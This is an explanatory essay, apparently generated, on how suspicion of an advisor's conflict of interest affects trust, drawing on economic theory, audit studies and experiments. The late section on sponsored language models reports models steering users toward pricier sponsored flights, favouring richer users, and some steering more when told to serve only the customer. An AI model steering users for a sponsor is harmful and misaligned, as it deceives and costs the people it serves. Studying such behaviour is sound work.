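# How suspected conflicts of interest affect trust in everything an advisor says

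## The question and the ideas it rests on

People give advice less weight when they suspect that the advisor gains from it. It is harder to say how far that suspicion should extend. Suppose a woman asks an AI assistant which mattress to buy. The assistant strongly praises one brand, and she wonders whether the manufacturer paid for the mention but can't tell from what is on the screen. The next day she tells the same assistant that she is about to take ibuprofen for her aching back. The assistant warns her against it because she already takes warfarin, a blood thinner, and the two together can cause serious bleeding.

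She could reason that a mattress company has no stake in her painkillers, so her doubts about yesterday's answer have no bearing on today's. This is local discounting, in which she gives less weight only to the statements that the payment could have influenced. Or she could decide that she can't trust anything said by an assistant that sells its recommendations, and swallow the tablet. This is global distrust, and the spread of her doubt from the mattress to the medicine is called spillover. Most of the evidence on which response people choose comes from human advisors, because researchers have had decades to study how people deal with doctors, brokers and mechanics who have something to sell, but very little time to do the same for assistants such as ChatGPT that carry advertising.

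### Advice that the buyer cannot check

Economists have long studied her difficulty. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) introduced the term "credence good" for a good or service whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after receiving it. The term extended an earlier classification by the economist Phillip Nelson, which *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) illustrates with petrol, clothes and wine. Buyers already know what petrol is like, but they have to inspect clothes before buying them and drink a wine to find out whether it is good.

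Economists have since come to use the definition in two ways. Some apply it to goods with a hidden attribute, such as organic food, where the buyer knows what she wants but cannot tell whether she got it. Others, including Dulleck and colleagues, apply it to cases where the buyer does not know what she needs. She can tell afterwards whether her problem is gone, but not whether something smaller or cheaper would have solved it. The second use fits advice better, because a buyer may find the mattress comfortable and still not know whether one at half the price would have been comfortable too.

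Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, describe how an expert can exploit this ignorance. A mechanic can replace an engine that needed only an adjustment (overtreatment), make a cheap repair when the car needed an expensive one (undertreatment), or make the cheap repair and bill for the expensive one (overcharging). Asking for the old part back, as motorists are sometimes told to do, proves that the mechanic replaced something, but not that the car needed a new part, unless the motorist can read the wear on the old one. Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, add that the knowledge gap alone does not create the problem. Diagnosis and repair are also cheaper to provide together, so the person who diagnoses the fault usually profits from fixing it.

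A small market in Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, puts numbers on how much rides on the expert's honesty. A customer has a big problem or a small one, with equal chances, and a cure is worth 10 to her. The expensive treatment costs the expert 6 and cures either problem. The cheap one costs 2 and cures only the small problem. If she stays away she gets 1.6. With no rule to bind the expert, a purely selfish one always gives the cheap treatment and charges the higher of two posted prices, *p*. The customer foresees this, and expects

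½(10 − *p*) + ½(0 − *p*) = 5 − *p*.

The customer comes in only if her expected payoff is at least 1.6, so *p* can be no more than 3.4. Because prices are whole numbers and experts compete, the price is 3. She then expects 2 and the expert earns 1, for a total of 3. Experts who gave every customer the right treatment would create 10 minus an average cost of 4, or 6, so half the market's potential value depends on honesty that the customer cannot check.

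Real people do somewhat better than this, because experts are more honest and customers more trusting than the model assumes. But when Erlei put language models in the expert's role, human customers were generally less willing to approach them than to approach human experts, unless a liability rule obliged the expert to solve the problem. This finding bears only loosely on commercial motives in an AI assistant. The game was abstract and had no advertising, and customers who stayed away might have doubted the machine's motives or just disliked dealing with a machine.

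Liability also mattered most in the experiment by Dulleck and colleagues, which had 936 participants. Obliging sellers to provide a good enough treatment made a large difference to how well the market worked, while letting buyers verify which treatment they had received made little difference. Someone who uses an assistant usually has only the weaker protection. She can read the whole answer, but she has no claim on anyone if a better mattress existed than the one it recommended.

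Users can check some of what an assistant produces, so not all of it is a credence good. They can run code to see if it works, and a user who goes to a restaurant soon learns whether it has closed down. But people also ask assistants for medical, financial and legal advice, which they mostly cannot evaluate. According to consumer reports that Erlei cites, between 62% and 74% of younger American adults use generative AI to manage their money. Warnings are especially hard to evaluate, because someone who heeds a warning doesn't see what would have happened otherwise. If the woman leaves the ibuprofen in its packet and does not bleed, she doesn't learn whether taking it would have made her bleed. If she takes it and comes to no harm, she learns very little, since even a real risk may well cause no harm on one occasion.

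### What counts as a conflict of interest

An advisor has a conflict of interest when they gain from advice that may not serve the person advised. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, written by a committee for American medicine, describes a conflict as a risk. The risk is that a secondary interest, such as income, will carry too much weight against the primary interest the professional is supposed to serve, such as the patient's health. The conflict exists whether or not it changes any decision. The committee insists on this partly because outsiders can rarely establish a doctor's motives and patients often can't judge whether a decision was sound. The second reason is the credence problem again, since patients who could check the advice would have less need to ask about the doctor's interests.

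Having a conflict of interest is different from acting on it. An advisor who shifts someone's choice towards the option that pays the advisor is steering. The OECD (2003) guidelines for public officials make the same distinction, and treat a private interest that has already corrupted an official's work as misconduct or abuse of office.

The guidelines also distinguish an actual conflict from an apparent one, where an interest seems able to sway an official but in fact is not. The National Academies committee objects that this distinction implies no real conflict exists until someone has behaved badly, and that it lets uninformed suspicion count as a charge against people whose conduct is proper. Medical organisations have mostly kept the distinction. *Policies on doctors’ declaration of interests in medical organisations*, a comparison of 31 such policies, found that 29 mention perceived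 interests, meaning those that an observer could reasonably suspect whether or not they exist.

The committee is probably right about rules for doctors, but the listener's suspicion also matters to the study of trust, because it can affect her trust whether or not it is true. An actual conflict is a fact about the advisor's situation, and the listener may not know about it. A disclosed conflict is one that the advisor or someone else has told her about. A suspected conflict is one she believes exists, and she may be wrong. The woman with the mattress has only a suspicion. The manufacturer may have paid for the recommendation, the assistant's maker may sell advertising but keep it away from the answers, or no money may have changed hands. An experimenter who tells participants about an advisor's commission removes this uncertainty, so results on disclosed conflicts can be applied to the woman's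 case only with some care.

### Three grounds of trust

Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone else's actions, in the expectation that they will do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor them. The last condition makes the definition suit credence goods, where monitoring isn't possible.

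They argue that trust rests on the truster's beliefs about the other party's ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability means skill within a particular domain. A firm may rely on an engineer's calculations without wanting the engineer to call an important customer. Benevolence means wanting to do the truster good for reasons other than profit. Integrity means keeping to principles that the truster finds acceptable, which normally rules out putting profit above everything else. The three can vary separately, and a perceived lack of any one of them can undermine trust.

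A suspected payment does not obviously affect an advisor's ability. An assistant that promotes a mattress may still have excellent information about warfarin. The suspicion damages trust in the advisor's benevolence and integrity. These two are hard to separate when the worry is money, so it is often simpler to speak of integrity (is the advisor honest with me?) and competence (does the advisor know?). Mayer and colleagues cite earlier work on professionals that used this same pair.

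Mayer and colleagues tie ability to a domain but don't limit integrity in the same way, which bears directly on spillover. A poor answer about wine need not lower anyone's opinion of the same advisor's tax advice, but a dishonest one might, if honesty carries over from one subject to the next. They also discuss a manager who treats other people badly but is reliably generous to one employee. They leave open whether that employee should trust the manager, since the employee may well wonder when the manager will treat them badly too.

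How much of an advisor's advice a listener has reason to doubt depends a good deal on whether the listener takes the payment as a fact about the advisor's situation or about the advisor's character. The National Academies committee says that finding a conflict is a judgment about the situation, not the person. A listener who agrees has reason to discount only the advice that the payment could have influenced. A listener who thinks that only a dishonest advisor would have taken the money has reason to doubt the advisor's other advice too.

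When the advisor is an AI assistant, it is unclear whose character users are judging. Mayer and colleagues meant their definition for parties whom people perceive as having a will, and users may differ on whether a language model has one. Many users may be judging the company behind the model. That could widen their distrust, since the same company is responsible for every answer. It could also narrow it if the company keeps its advertising business well away from medical questions, but users have no easy way to find out whether it does.

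### Four widths of distrust

Distrust can therefore be narrow or wide. In *Trust in automation*, a review of how people come to rely on machines, Lee and See use "specificity" for the degree to which trust attaches to one part or function of a system instead of the whole. The same idea gives four widths of distrust in an advisor.

The woman may doubt only the paid item, the mattress. She may doubt the whole topic and stop taking the assistant's advice on bedding, or on shopping generally. She may doubt everything the assistant tells her, including the warning about bleeding. Or she may doubt all advisors of that kind, including assistants from companies that have never sold an advertisement. The National Academies committee worries about this broadest form of doubt in medicine, where one doctor's conduct can reduce patients' confidence in colleagues and in the whole profession. The committee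 gives this as a reason for having rules, not as a measured effect.

Wider distrust can still be reasonable, depending on what the money could have influenced. If a company sells one shopping recommendation, it may well sell others, so doubting the whole topic can still be local discounting. A payment could even influence the medicine warning. If a company that makes a rival painkiller advertises on the assistant, the woman has some reason to double-check advice against taking ibuprofen. If the advertiser makes ibuprofen, the same advice is a warning against interest, one that could lose the advisor money or standing, and she has extra reason to believe it.

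To be of much use here, a study has to measure trust in the advisor's other statements as well as in the sponsored recommendation. If researchers ask only how far people trust an assistant's sponsored mattress recommendation, someone who distrusts only that recommendation will give the same answer as someone who distrusts everything the assistant says.

### Calibrated trust

The goal is presumably calibrated trust, rather than simply more or less trust. Wischnewski et al. (2023) describe calibrated trust as a match between how trustworthy a system seems and how trustworthy it is. Lee and See distinguish two aspects of this match. Calibration is whether the level of trust corresponds to what the system can do. Too much trust is overtrust, and too little is distrust. Resolution is how sharply trust rises and falls as the system's capability does. Their opening examples are of machines that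 failed, such as a faulty navigation system that a cruise ship's crew relied on while the ship drifted off course for 24 hours. The examples don't involve owners who stood to gain from the error, but the distinction between calibration and resolution also applies to paid advice.

Suppose an assistant gives 100 pieces of advice. 80 are good, and 20 are bad because someone paid for them. A trusting user accepts nine in ten of each kind. Then she hears about the payments, and her behaviour can change in quite different ways.

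| | Trusting user | Blanket scepticism | Better discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good advice accepted | 72 | 40 | 72 |
| Good advice rejected | 8 | 40 | 8 |
| Bad advice accepted | 18 | 10 | 4 |
| Bad advice rejected | 2 | 10 | 16 |

In the middle column she applies blanket scepticism, accepting half of all advice whether it is good or bad. She accepts only 10 pieces of bad advice, down from 18, but she is no better than before at telling good advice from bad. She also rejects 32 pieces of good advice she used to accept, so she makes the right choice 50 times instead of 74. In the last column she rejects most of the bad advice and keeps the good, and makes the right choice 88 times. An experiment that measured only how often people followed bad advice would show an improvement in both columns.

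Calibrated trust has to be high where the advisor is reliable and low where it is not, which requires resolution as well as the right overall level. If an assistant is right 80% of the time, a user who accepts 80% of its advice on every topic has the right overall level of trust but does not distinguish its reliable advice from its unreliable advice.

Blanket scepticism can sometimes be the right response. If 80 of the 100 pieces of advice had been bad and 20 good, the same shift to accepting half of everything would have raised her right choices from 26 to 50. A table of counts also leaves out the stakes. An overpriced mattress costs her some money, while rejecting the warning could put her in hospital, so a user who avoids several bad purchases but ignores one sound warning may still end up much worse off.

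An experimenter can fill in a table like this because they decided beforehand which advice is good. For a credence good, the woman never learns from her own experience which row she is in, so she has to rely on what she knows or guesses about the advisor's incentives.

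## What theory says a careful listener should do

A listener who cannot check advice can still ask why the advisor gave it. Economists have worked out what she should conclude, mostly with models of "cheap talk", meaning statements that carry no direct penalty or expense for the speaker and that the listener can't verify. The listener in these models knows what each kind of advisor stands to gain and updates her beliefs by the rules of probability. Few people reason so carefully, so the models are more useful as a standard for judging people's responses than as a prediction of them.

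### Advice from an advisor with a known bias

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analysed the basic case, in which an informed advisor speaks to a listener, who then makes a decision that affects them both. The advisor wants a somewhat different decision from the one that is best for the listener, and the listener knows this. In equilibrium, when neither could do better by changing only their own behaviour, the advisor reveals only the range in which the truth lies. The closer their interests, the more the advisor can reveal.

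Suppose, for example, that the right amount for the woman to spend on a mattress is anywhere between $0 and $1,000, with every amount equally likely. Only the advisor knows the right amount, and the advisor wants her to spend $100 more than that. If she believed exact figures, the advisor would add $100 to each one. She would learn to subtract $100, the advisor would add more, and soon she couldn't learn anything from the figures.

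A careful listener can still trust a vaguer statement. Suppose the advisor says only "a cheap one will do" when the right amount is below $300 and "you need a better one" when it is above. She then spends the average of the range, which is $150 or $650. An advisor who knows that $300 is right would like her to spend $400, which is equally far from $150 and $650. If the right amount is any lower, the advisor prefers her to spend $150, and if it is any higher, $650, so there is no reason to lie. But if the advisor wanted her to overspend by $250 or more, even this vague advice would not be credible, and she should ignore it.

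According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, an advisor who wants exactly what the listener wants can reveal everything, but one who gains only when the listener loses can tell her nothing useful.

### When the listener only suspects a bias

Someone who is told which mattress to buy may not know whether anyone paid for the recommendation. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, modelled a listener who is unsure of the advisor's motives and can judge them only by what the advisor does. An advisor becomes credible by repeatedly being accurate. But a dishonest advisor can also build this reputation, then use it to lie when the gain is large enough. A long run of good answers about recipes and train times is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the advisor will be honest when a lot of money is at stake.

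Sobel assumed that an honest advisor tells the truth. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, showed that an honest advisor may have a reason not to. In this model the honest advisor wants exactly what the listener wants, while the biased one always wants her to do the same thing, such as buy a product. Suppose the product is as likely to be good as bad, advisors judge it correctly three times out of four, and the listener thinks her advisor is as likely to be honest as biased. Suppose also that an honest advisor says what they believe and a biased one always says "buy". Advice to buy then raises the chance that the product is good from 50% to 58%. The same advice would raise it to 75% if she knew the advisor was honest.

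The advice also changes her opinion of the advisor. If they say "don't buy", she can be sure they are honest, because a biased advisor would never say it. If they say "buy" and the product turns out to be good, the chance that they are honest falls from 50% to 43%. The chance falls to 20% if the product turns out to be bad, and to 33% if she never finds out, as with a credence good.

An honest advisor loses credibility by recommending the product, even when they are right. If they expect to give the listener more important advice later, they may tell her not to buy something they believe is good. Once honest advisors do this often, "don't buy" carries little information either. Morris proves that if later decisions matter enough, advice on the present one conveys nothing. The listener ignores the advice, which leaves the advisor no reason to make it informative, so she is right to ignore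 it. Economists call this a babbling equilibrium, and it exists in every model of cheap talk, even when both sides would gain from honest advice.

Her suspicion can also help her. It can push a biased advisor into giving some honest advice, and it helps her learn whom to believe next time. Morris finds that the overall effect can be good or bad. The result also depends on the advisor's information being hard to prove. If an assistant can show her the official drug label with its warning about ibuprofen and warfarin, she has much less need to guess at the assistant's motives.

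This reasoning makes a warning against interest a little less pure than it seems. Such a warning improves the advisor's reputation, so an honest advisor has a reason to give slightly too many, and a biased one has a reason to give a few when little money is at stake. (Whether real listeners give these warnings extra credit is a matter for experiments.)

Chung and Harbaugh, in *Biased Recommendations from Biased and Unbiased Experts*, tested the hidden-bias prediction with 80 students. Half were consultants, who knew which of two projects was better for a client. The client could take either project or a private alternative that paid the consultant nothing. When consultants earned the same from both projects, they recommended the worse one about one time in ten. In another round, clients knew only that there was an even chance that their consultant earned twice as much from project A as from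 project B. When B was better, biased consultants recommended A 56% of the time. When A was better, unbiased consultants recommended B 51% of the time, apparently because B looked less suspicious.

Clients accepted 52% of the recommendations for A and 72% of those for B, so they doubted the suspicious advice but mostly missed the lies told to avoid suspicion. The experiment had only four sessions, and even the unbiased consultants earned nothing without a sale. An AI assistant would slant its advice this way only if its maker had given it a similar reason to protect its credibility.

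### Advice on several matters at once

Morris's model assumes that a biased advisor is biased in every decision, so a listener's distrust should carry over from one decision to the next. It is less obvious what the listener should do when the advisor's stake varies by subject.

Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2007), in *Comparative cheap talk*, found that an advisor who exaggerates everything can still make believable comparisons. If a professor wants all her students to get jobs, an employer learns nothing when she calls one of them excellent. But the employer can believe her when she ranks one above another, because praising one means marking down the other. Suppose the employer thinks each of two students is equally likely to fall anywhere on a scale from 0 to 1. After a ranking, the employer's estimates move from 0.5 for both students to 0.67 for the higher-ranked one and 0.33 for the other.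 With many students, a full ranking reveals almost everything the professor knows.

Unequal stakes make an advisor's ranking less credible. If the professor has a favourite, or a shop assistant earns a larger commission on one mattress, the ranking becomes suspect, and a large enough difference can make it worthless to the listener. In the later paper *Persuasion by Cheap Talk*, Chakraborty and Harbaugh showed that some comparison stays credible however unequal the stakes, provided the listener knows the advisor's bias and the bias doesn't depend on the truth. Their example is a news network that gains four times as much from exaggerating one political scandal as from exaggerating another. Viewers should raise their estimate of a scandal's seriousness only slightly when the network plays up the first, but a lot when it plays up the second.

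The same logic applies to some warnings. A pharmacy that earns the same on two painkillers has no reason to mislead the woman about which is safer with warfarin, though it may play down the risk that both carry.

*On the Limits of Communication in Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Levy and Razin, 2007) is more pessimistic, because a statement about one matter often carries information about another. Suppose the woman asks the assistant how serious her back trouble is. The assistant has no stake in the medical answer itself, but serious back trouble is a reason to buy an expensive mattress. If the assistant earns a lot of money from expensive mattresses, it has a reason to exaggerate, and a careful listener should doubt the medical answer as well.

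*Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, an earlier working paper by Levy and Razin, explains how a conflict over one matter can undermine advice about another. Any such problem can be split into a part on which the advisor and listener agree and a part on which they conflict. The advisor will speak honestly about the first part only if this doesn't change what the listener does about the second. That condition rarely holds, because the two parts are usually related. Levy and Razin prove that when the conflict is large enough, communication is possible only in special cases that almost any small change to the assumptions would rule out. The *Supplement to "On the Limits of Communication in Multidimensional Cheap Talk"* (Levy and Razin, 2007) gives a milder result. Under a condition on how the two matters are related, a large conflict caps the number of different responses that advice can produce, however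 many situations the advisor can tell apart.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because they assume different kinds of advisor. In Levy and Razin's model, the advisor wants a decision some distance from the truth, so their preferred decision changes with the truth. The advisor in *Persuasion by Cheap Talk* wants the same thing whatever the truth is. Chakraborty and Harbaugh also show that as the first kind of preference approaches the second, the gain from lying shrinks to zero. An advisor with even a slight dislike of lying would then probably stay honest.

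How far the woman's distrust should extend depends a lot on whether the two subjects are linked. Whether ibuprofen is dangerous with warfarin has no bearing on which mattress she should buy, so even a huge stake in mattresses gives the assistant no reason to lie about the drugs. But the seriousness of her back trouble does affect which mattress she should buy, so she can reasonably distrust what the assistant says about her back without distrusting the drug warning.

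A second advisor can help where the subjects are linked. Levy and Razin discuss a proof by the economist Marco Battaglini that a listener with two advisors can learn everything by relying on each only where that advisor has no conflict with her. The proof assumes that both advisors know exactly the same facts, which is unlikely for two doctors or two chatbots.

### Recommendations inflated for profit

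The models so far take the advisor's bias as given. Peitz and Sobolev, in *Inflated Recommendations*, explain why a firm that knows its customers well might choose to recommend products to people they don't suit.

Suppose a product costs $75 to make. Half the customers are flexible and value it at $90. The other half are picky. It is worth $110 to half of them and $30 to the rest, and only the firm knows which are which. If the firm charges $90 and recommends the product only to the picky customers it suits, those customers and the flexible ones all buy it, and the firm earns an average of $11.25 per customer. If the firm also recommends it to one in three of the picky customers it doesn't suit, a picky customer who gets a recommendation has a 75% chance of a good match. The product is then worth $90 to her on average, so she will still pay the price. The firm's profit rises to $12.50 per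 customer, but the mismatched customers pay $90 for a product worth $30 to them.

Peitz and Sobolev show that an intermediary that makes recommendations and charges the seller a fee can adopt the same policy of inflating recommendations. It inflates them less often if customers can take its recommendation and then buy directly from the seller. A rule against inflated recommendations can make the market work better, but in some conditions it makes the market work worse.

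In Peitz and Sobolev's model, customers know how often the firm inflates its recommendations, but listening is still reasonable because a recommendation raises the chance of a good match from 50% to 75%. Peitz and Sobolev mention voice assistants such as Alexa and Siri, which typically give a single recommendation, but their argument is about a monopolist's prices, and they don't test any assistants.

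### What a warning is worth

When an advisor gives a warning, how much a suspected conflict of interest should change a listener's trust in it depends on what a biased advisor would do. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability given new evidence, gives the size of that change.

Suppose danger is present in 100 of 1,000 cases. An honest advisor warns in 90% of the dangerous cases and, by mistake, in 10% of the safe ones. That makes 90 correct warnings and 90 false ones, so a warning raises the probability of danger from 0.10 to 0.50. The advisor stays silent in 10 dangerous cases and 810 safe ones, so silence lowers the probability to 10/820, or about 0.012.

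Now suppose the listener thinks there is a 0.6 chance that the advisor is biased. Let *d* be the share of dangerous cases in which a biased advisor warns, and *s* the share of safe cases. The overall chance of a warning is then

*D* = 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6*d* when there is danger, and

*S* = 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6*s* when there is none.

If the prior probability of danger is 0.1, and an advisor warns with probability *D* when there is danger and *S* when there isn't, then by Bayes' rule the probability of danger after a warning is 0.1*D* / (0.1*D* + 0.9*S*). The result depends a good deal on the advisor's kind of bias.

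| What a biased advisor does | Danger after a warning | Danger after silence |
|---|---|---|
| Warns as an honest one would, having no stake in this danger | 0.50 | 0.012 |
| Never warns, because warnings cost sales | 0.50 | 0.069 |
| Always warns, because warnings sell something | 0.14 | 0.012 |
| Warns carelessly, in 60% of dangerous and 40% of safe cases | 0.22 | 0.041 |

If biased advisors never give warnings that would cost them sales, a careful listener should trust a warning as much as before, because only an honest advisor would give it. She should trust silence less, since danger is now almost six times as likely when the advisor says nothing. If the assistant earns money from ibuprofen and doesn't mention any risk, she has good reason to ask a pharmacist.

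The opposite happens when warnings help sell a product, as they might if the assistant's advertiser makes a rival painkiller. A warning then raises the probability only from 0.10 to 0.14, but silence reassures her as much as it would from an honest advisor. In both cases her doubt is still local discounting.

The careless advisor has nothing to gain either way from the warning but is bad at telling danger from safety, so their warnings and their silence are both less informative. This is the only row in which a conflict over mattresses could give the listener a reason to doubt a warning about medicine.

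Even then, she shouldn't treat the warning as worthless. The probability of danger after a warning never falls below the 0.10 she started with. Whether she should heed it depends on the stakes. If the harm would be eight times as bad as taking the precaution, the precaution is worth taking whenever the probability of danger exceeds 0.125. She wouldn't take it without a warning, but she should after a warning from any of these advisors. If the harm would be only four times as bad, the threshold is 0.25, and she should ignore warnings from an advisor who may be careless or may be selling something.

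### When distrust should spread

Global distrust is therefore reasonable only if the conflict is evidence about the advisor's care or honesty elsewhere. The strength of that evidence depends on how much more often careless advisors take payments than careful ones. Suppose one advisor in five is careless, and careless advisors take manufacturers' money 90% of the time while careful ones take it 30% of the time. When a listener learns that her advisor takes the money, the chance that the advisor is careless rises from 20% to 43%. The probability of danger after one of the advisor's warnings falls from 37% to 27%.

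If every advisor in a profession takes the money, learning that this one does reveals nothing about their character, and the probability stays at 0.37. The same payment can therefore justify distrusting an advisor on other topics if most of the profession refuses it, but gives almost no reason to do so if it is routine. A listener who treats every conflict as a character flaw will often distrust too widely, and experiments on carry-over between tasks have tried to measure how widely people distrust in practice.

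How an advisor handled a conflict of interest can also be informative. An advisor who lied about a payment has shown a willingness to lie, which is more relevant to the rest of their advice than the payment is.

### One model and one company

An AI assistant doesn't automatically meet this condition just because the same model and the same company produce the mattress recommendation and the drug warning. To justify distrusting everything the assistant says, the payment must also change how it answers other questions or reveal something about how carefully the company built it. None of these economists analysed such an assistant, so applying their results to one rests on argument rather than evidence.

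How widely a careful listener should distrust an AI model depends on how the company behind it sells influence. If the company adds an advertisement after the model has finished its answer, the model writes a drug warning just as it would have without the advertiser. If the company instructs the model to favour certain brands only in answers about shopping, its mattress recommendations become biased, but its drug warnings should be unaffected. If the company trains the model to increase sales, the case for wider distrust is stronger, because training changes the model that answers every question. A model that has learned to please buyers might become less careful about telling them things they don't want to hear.

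A user usually can't see which of these happened, so she has to put some probability on each. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that commercial training made the assistant as careless as the careless advisor in the table, and that otherwise it is as good as the honest one. The probability of danger after a warning is then 0.43, not much below 0.50. She would have to be far more suspicious for the warning to lose most of its value as evidence.

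The company's character matters too. A company that secretly sells recommendations may also cut corners on medical safety, since the same managers could be responsible for both. But a bad mattress recommendation makes the company money, while a missed drug interaction could bring lawsuits and bad publicity. If all its competitors sell recommendations too, a listener can learn little from the practice about how this company differs from them.

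Another drawback of relying on a single model is that asking it again doesn't provide an independent second opinion. If the model is wrong about warfarin, it may well repeat the mistake however she phrases the question. A pharmacist, or an assistant from a company with different advertisers, would be a better check.

But the condition is also easier to test with a single model than with a human advisor. Researchers can ask the assistant the same thousand questions about drug interactions before and after the company starts selling recommendations, and count the missed warnings and the false ones. Those counts give direct estimates of the error rates, which a listener has to guess when the advisor is a person. If the rates don't change, the money from mattress recommendations gives the woman no reason to doubt the warning about ibuprofen.

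## Whether paid advisors steer their clients, and whether the clients notice

The economists' models cover how far a listener should doubt an advisor she suspects of a conflict of interest, but not how often advisors with a conflict steer people, or whether she would suspect anything without a hint from someone else. Most suspicion is a mistake if such advisors rarely steer. But if they often do and hardly anyone notices, people trust them too much to begin with, and some loss of trust just corrects that.

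### Financial advisers under cover

Clients usually can't tell whether an adviser steered them, because financial advice is a credence good, meaning its quality is hard to judge even after buying it. To address this problem in *The Market for Financial Advice*, Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012) sent trained auditors posing as ordinary clients to financial advisers. The auditors presented different investment portfolios, and the researchers knew what flaws, if any, each one had.

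Some portfolios contained a mistake that benefits advisers. For instance, a client who chases returns keeps moving money into whatever has recently done well, which tends to generate fees. Other portfolios went against the advisers' interests. One contained company stock, which exposes the client to losses if that company fails, and another contained index funds, which track a whole market and charge very low fees.

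This mix helps to separate self-interest from lack of skill, because an adviser who knew little about investing would have no particular reason to favor mistakes that made advisers money. The advisers failed to correct their clients' mistakes, and often reinforced the ones that earned advisers money. They encouraged clients to chase returns and pushed actively managed funds, in which a manager picks the investments for a higher fee. They did this even when the client arrived with a well-diversified, low-fee portfolio.

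The client with the low-fee portfolio offers the strongest evidence of steering, because the adviser recommended replacing a portfolio that needed little change. Advice to sell company stock would be weaker evidence, since selling would help the client and also free up money for the adviser to manage.

The audit doesn't show that the advisers were lying. Some may sincerely believe that active funds are worth the fees, perhaps because their business depends on it. The client pays the same fees either way, but only a lie would give her much reason to doubt the adviser on other subjects.

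Schoar told Congress that paying advisers through fees can lead to serious conflicts of interest, and that poorly informed customers can make the problem worse. Less scrupulous advisers may lure these customers with exaggerated claims, which makes it hard for honest advisers to compete. If so, competition won't necessarily end steering, because customers would first have to recognise the honest advisers.

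### Investors who take analysts at their word

The auditors knew what to look for, so their visits can't show whether an ordinary client would have noticed. Stock market trades are better evidence, because they show what people did after reading advice from someone with a known conflict.

Security analysts publish recommendations to buy, hold or sell shares. Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2007) report in *Are small investors naive about incentives?* that analysts tend to bias these recommendations upwards, particularly if they have ties to the underwriter, the bank that handles a company's sale of shares. A bank that wants a company's business has a reason to rate its stock highly. A careful reader would therefore treat "buy" as a lukewarm recommendation and "hold" as a negative one.

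Malmendier and Shanthikumar used trades on the New York Stock Exchange to compare large traders, who are mostly institutions, with small traders, who are mostly individuals. The large traders adjusted for the bias. They bought after a "strong buy", showed no unusual reaction to a "buy" and sold after a "hold". Small traders took the words literally, so they bought after a "buy" and did little after a "hold".

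Malmendier and Shanthikumar found that large traders discounted positive recommendations more heavily when the analyst had ties to the underwriter. Small traders did not distinguish between analysts with and without such ties, and they earned abnormally low returns as a result.

The large traders discounted each recommendation according to the analyst's stake but still used the information in it, much as a careful listener should. They did not become sceptical of everything the analyst said. Their response also shows that some people discount a conflict of interest without a researcher pointing it out.

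Small traders could also have found out about the conflict, since the documents for a share offering name the underwriters. But they would have had to look up the name and understand why it mattered. That is worth the effort for a pension fund with millions at stake, but perhaps not for someone buying a few shares. Small traders may have been too busy to check rather than naive, and we can't tell which from their trades.

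A person asking an AI assistant about mattresses is probably more like the small trader, because she rarely buys one and has no staff to investigate who paid whom. The trades also don't show whether distrust spreads to an advisor's other advice, because they cover only the analysts' advice on shares, where the analysts had the conflict.

### Language models with a sponsor

Researchers can give a language model a conflict of interest by writing one into its system prompt, the operator's standing instructions, which users don't normally see. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this with 23 models in *Ads in AI Chatbots?* They sort conflicts into seven types, ranging from recommending an overpriced product to promoting a harmful one. The types are based on advertising regulation and some maxims of conversation from linguistics, such as telling the truth and saying no more than the listener needs.

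In the main test of a study of 23 models, each model worked as an assistant on a flight-booking site that had sponsorship agreements with certain airlines. A user asked for help with a trip, and the model could recommend a sponsored flight or a comparable one at about half the price. Eighteen of the models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast did so 83% of the time.

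The models' recommendations also depended on how rich the user seemed. Wu and colleagues gave each user an occupation and life circumstances that suggested a high or low income. On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight to 64% of the richer users and 49% of the poorer ones. Only eight models still recommended it to poorer users more than half the time. When models reasoned step by step before answering, the rate rose by 17.5 percentage points for richer users and fell by 9 points for poorer users, though the uncertainty around the fall was large enough to include no change.

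To find out what the models were responding to, Wu and colleagues varied the user's wealth and the site's commission. They describe the probability that a model recommends the sponsored flight as

*P* = σ( α + β(*c*₀ − *c*₁)/*w* + γ*r**c*₁ ),

where *c*₁ is the price of the sponsored flight, *c*₀ the price of the cheaper one, *w* the user's wealth and *r* the commission rate. The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The term with β measures how much the model cares about the user's loss, and the term with γ how much it cares about the site's income. Dividing by wealth means that the same loss counts for more when the user is poor. An extra $750 is 15% of everything owned by a user with $5,000, but less than 0.4% for a user with $200,000.

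Most models responded to the user's wealth, but fewer responded consistently to the commission. In a replication reported in *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026), the older model GPT-3.5 Turbo was tested with the commission at 10%. It recommended the sponsored flight to 10% of users who had $500, 70% of those who had $5,000 and 88% of those who had $200,000. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the rate by at most 7 percentage points.

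GPT-3.5 Turbo steered almost as much for a 1% commission as for a 20% one, seemingly because it treated the sponsorship as an instruction to follow. News of a small commission is therefore less reassuring to a user than it would be in economists' models, where an advisor with a small stake has little reason to mislead.

When Wu and colleagues instructed models to act only in the customer's interest, many steered less, though their steering rates often stayed well above zero. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini mostly steered more under this instruction, and often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time.

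The exact percentages are uncertain because another language model classified the answers. Maier and colleagues ran the test on ten newer open-weight models, which anyone can download, and had three models judge the same 1,000 answers. The share of sponsored recommendations was 47%, 65% or 71%, depending on the judge. An early version of their program gave 4.7% because the judge used up its word limit before giving a verdict. The difference between rich and poor users was more consistent and appeared in all ten models.

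The tests also created a kind of advertising that the main companies say they don't sell. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, reviewed the companies' public documents as of May 2026. They found that the major assistants with advertising kept it visibly separate from the answer, and that no company had documented selling insertions into the answer. The results from Wu and colleagues therefore show what many models would do if an operator asked, but they aren't evidence that a particular assistant is doing it now.

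### Well behaved on one task and not on another

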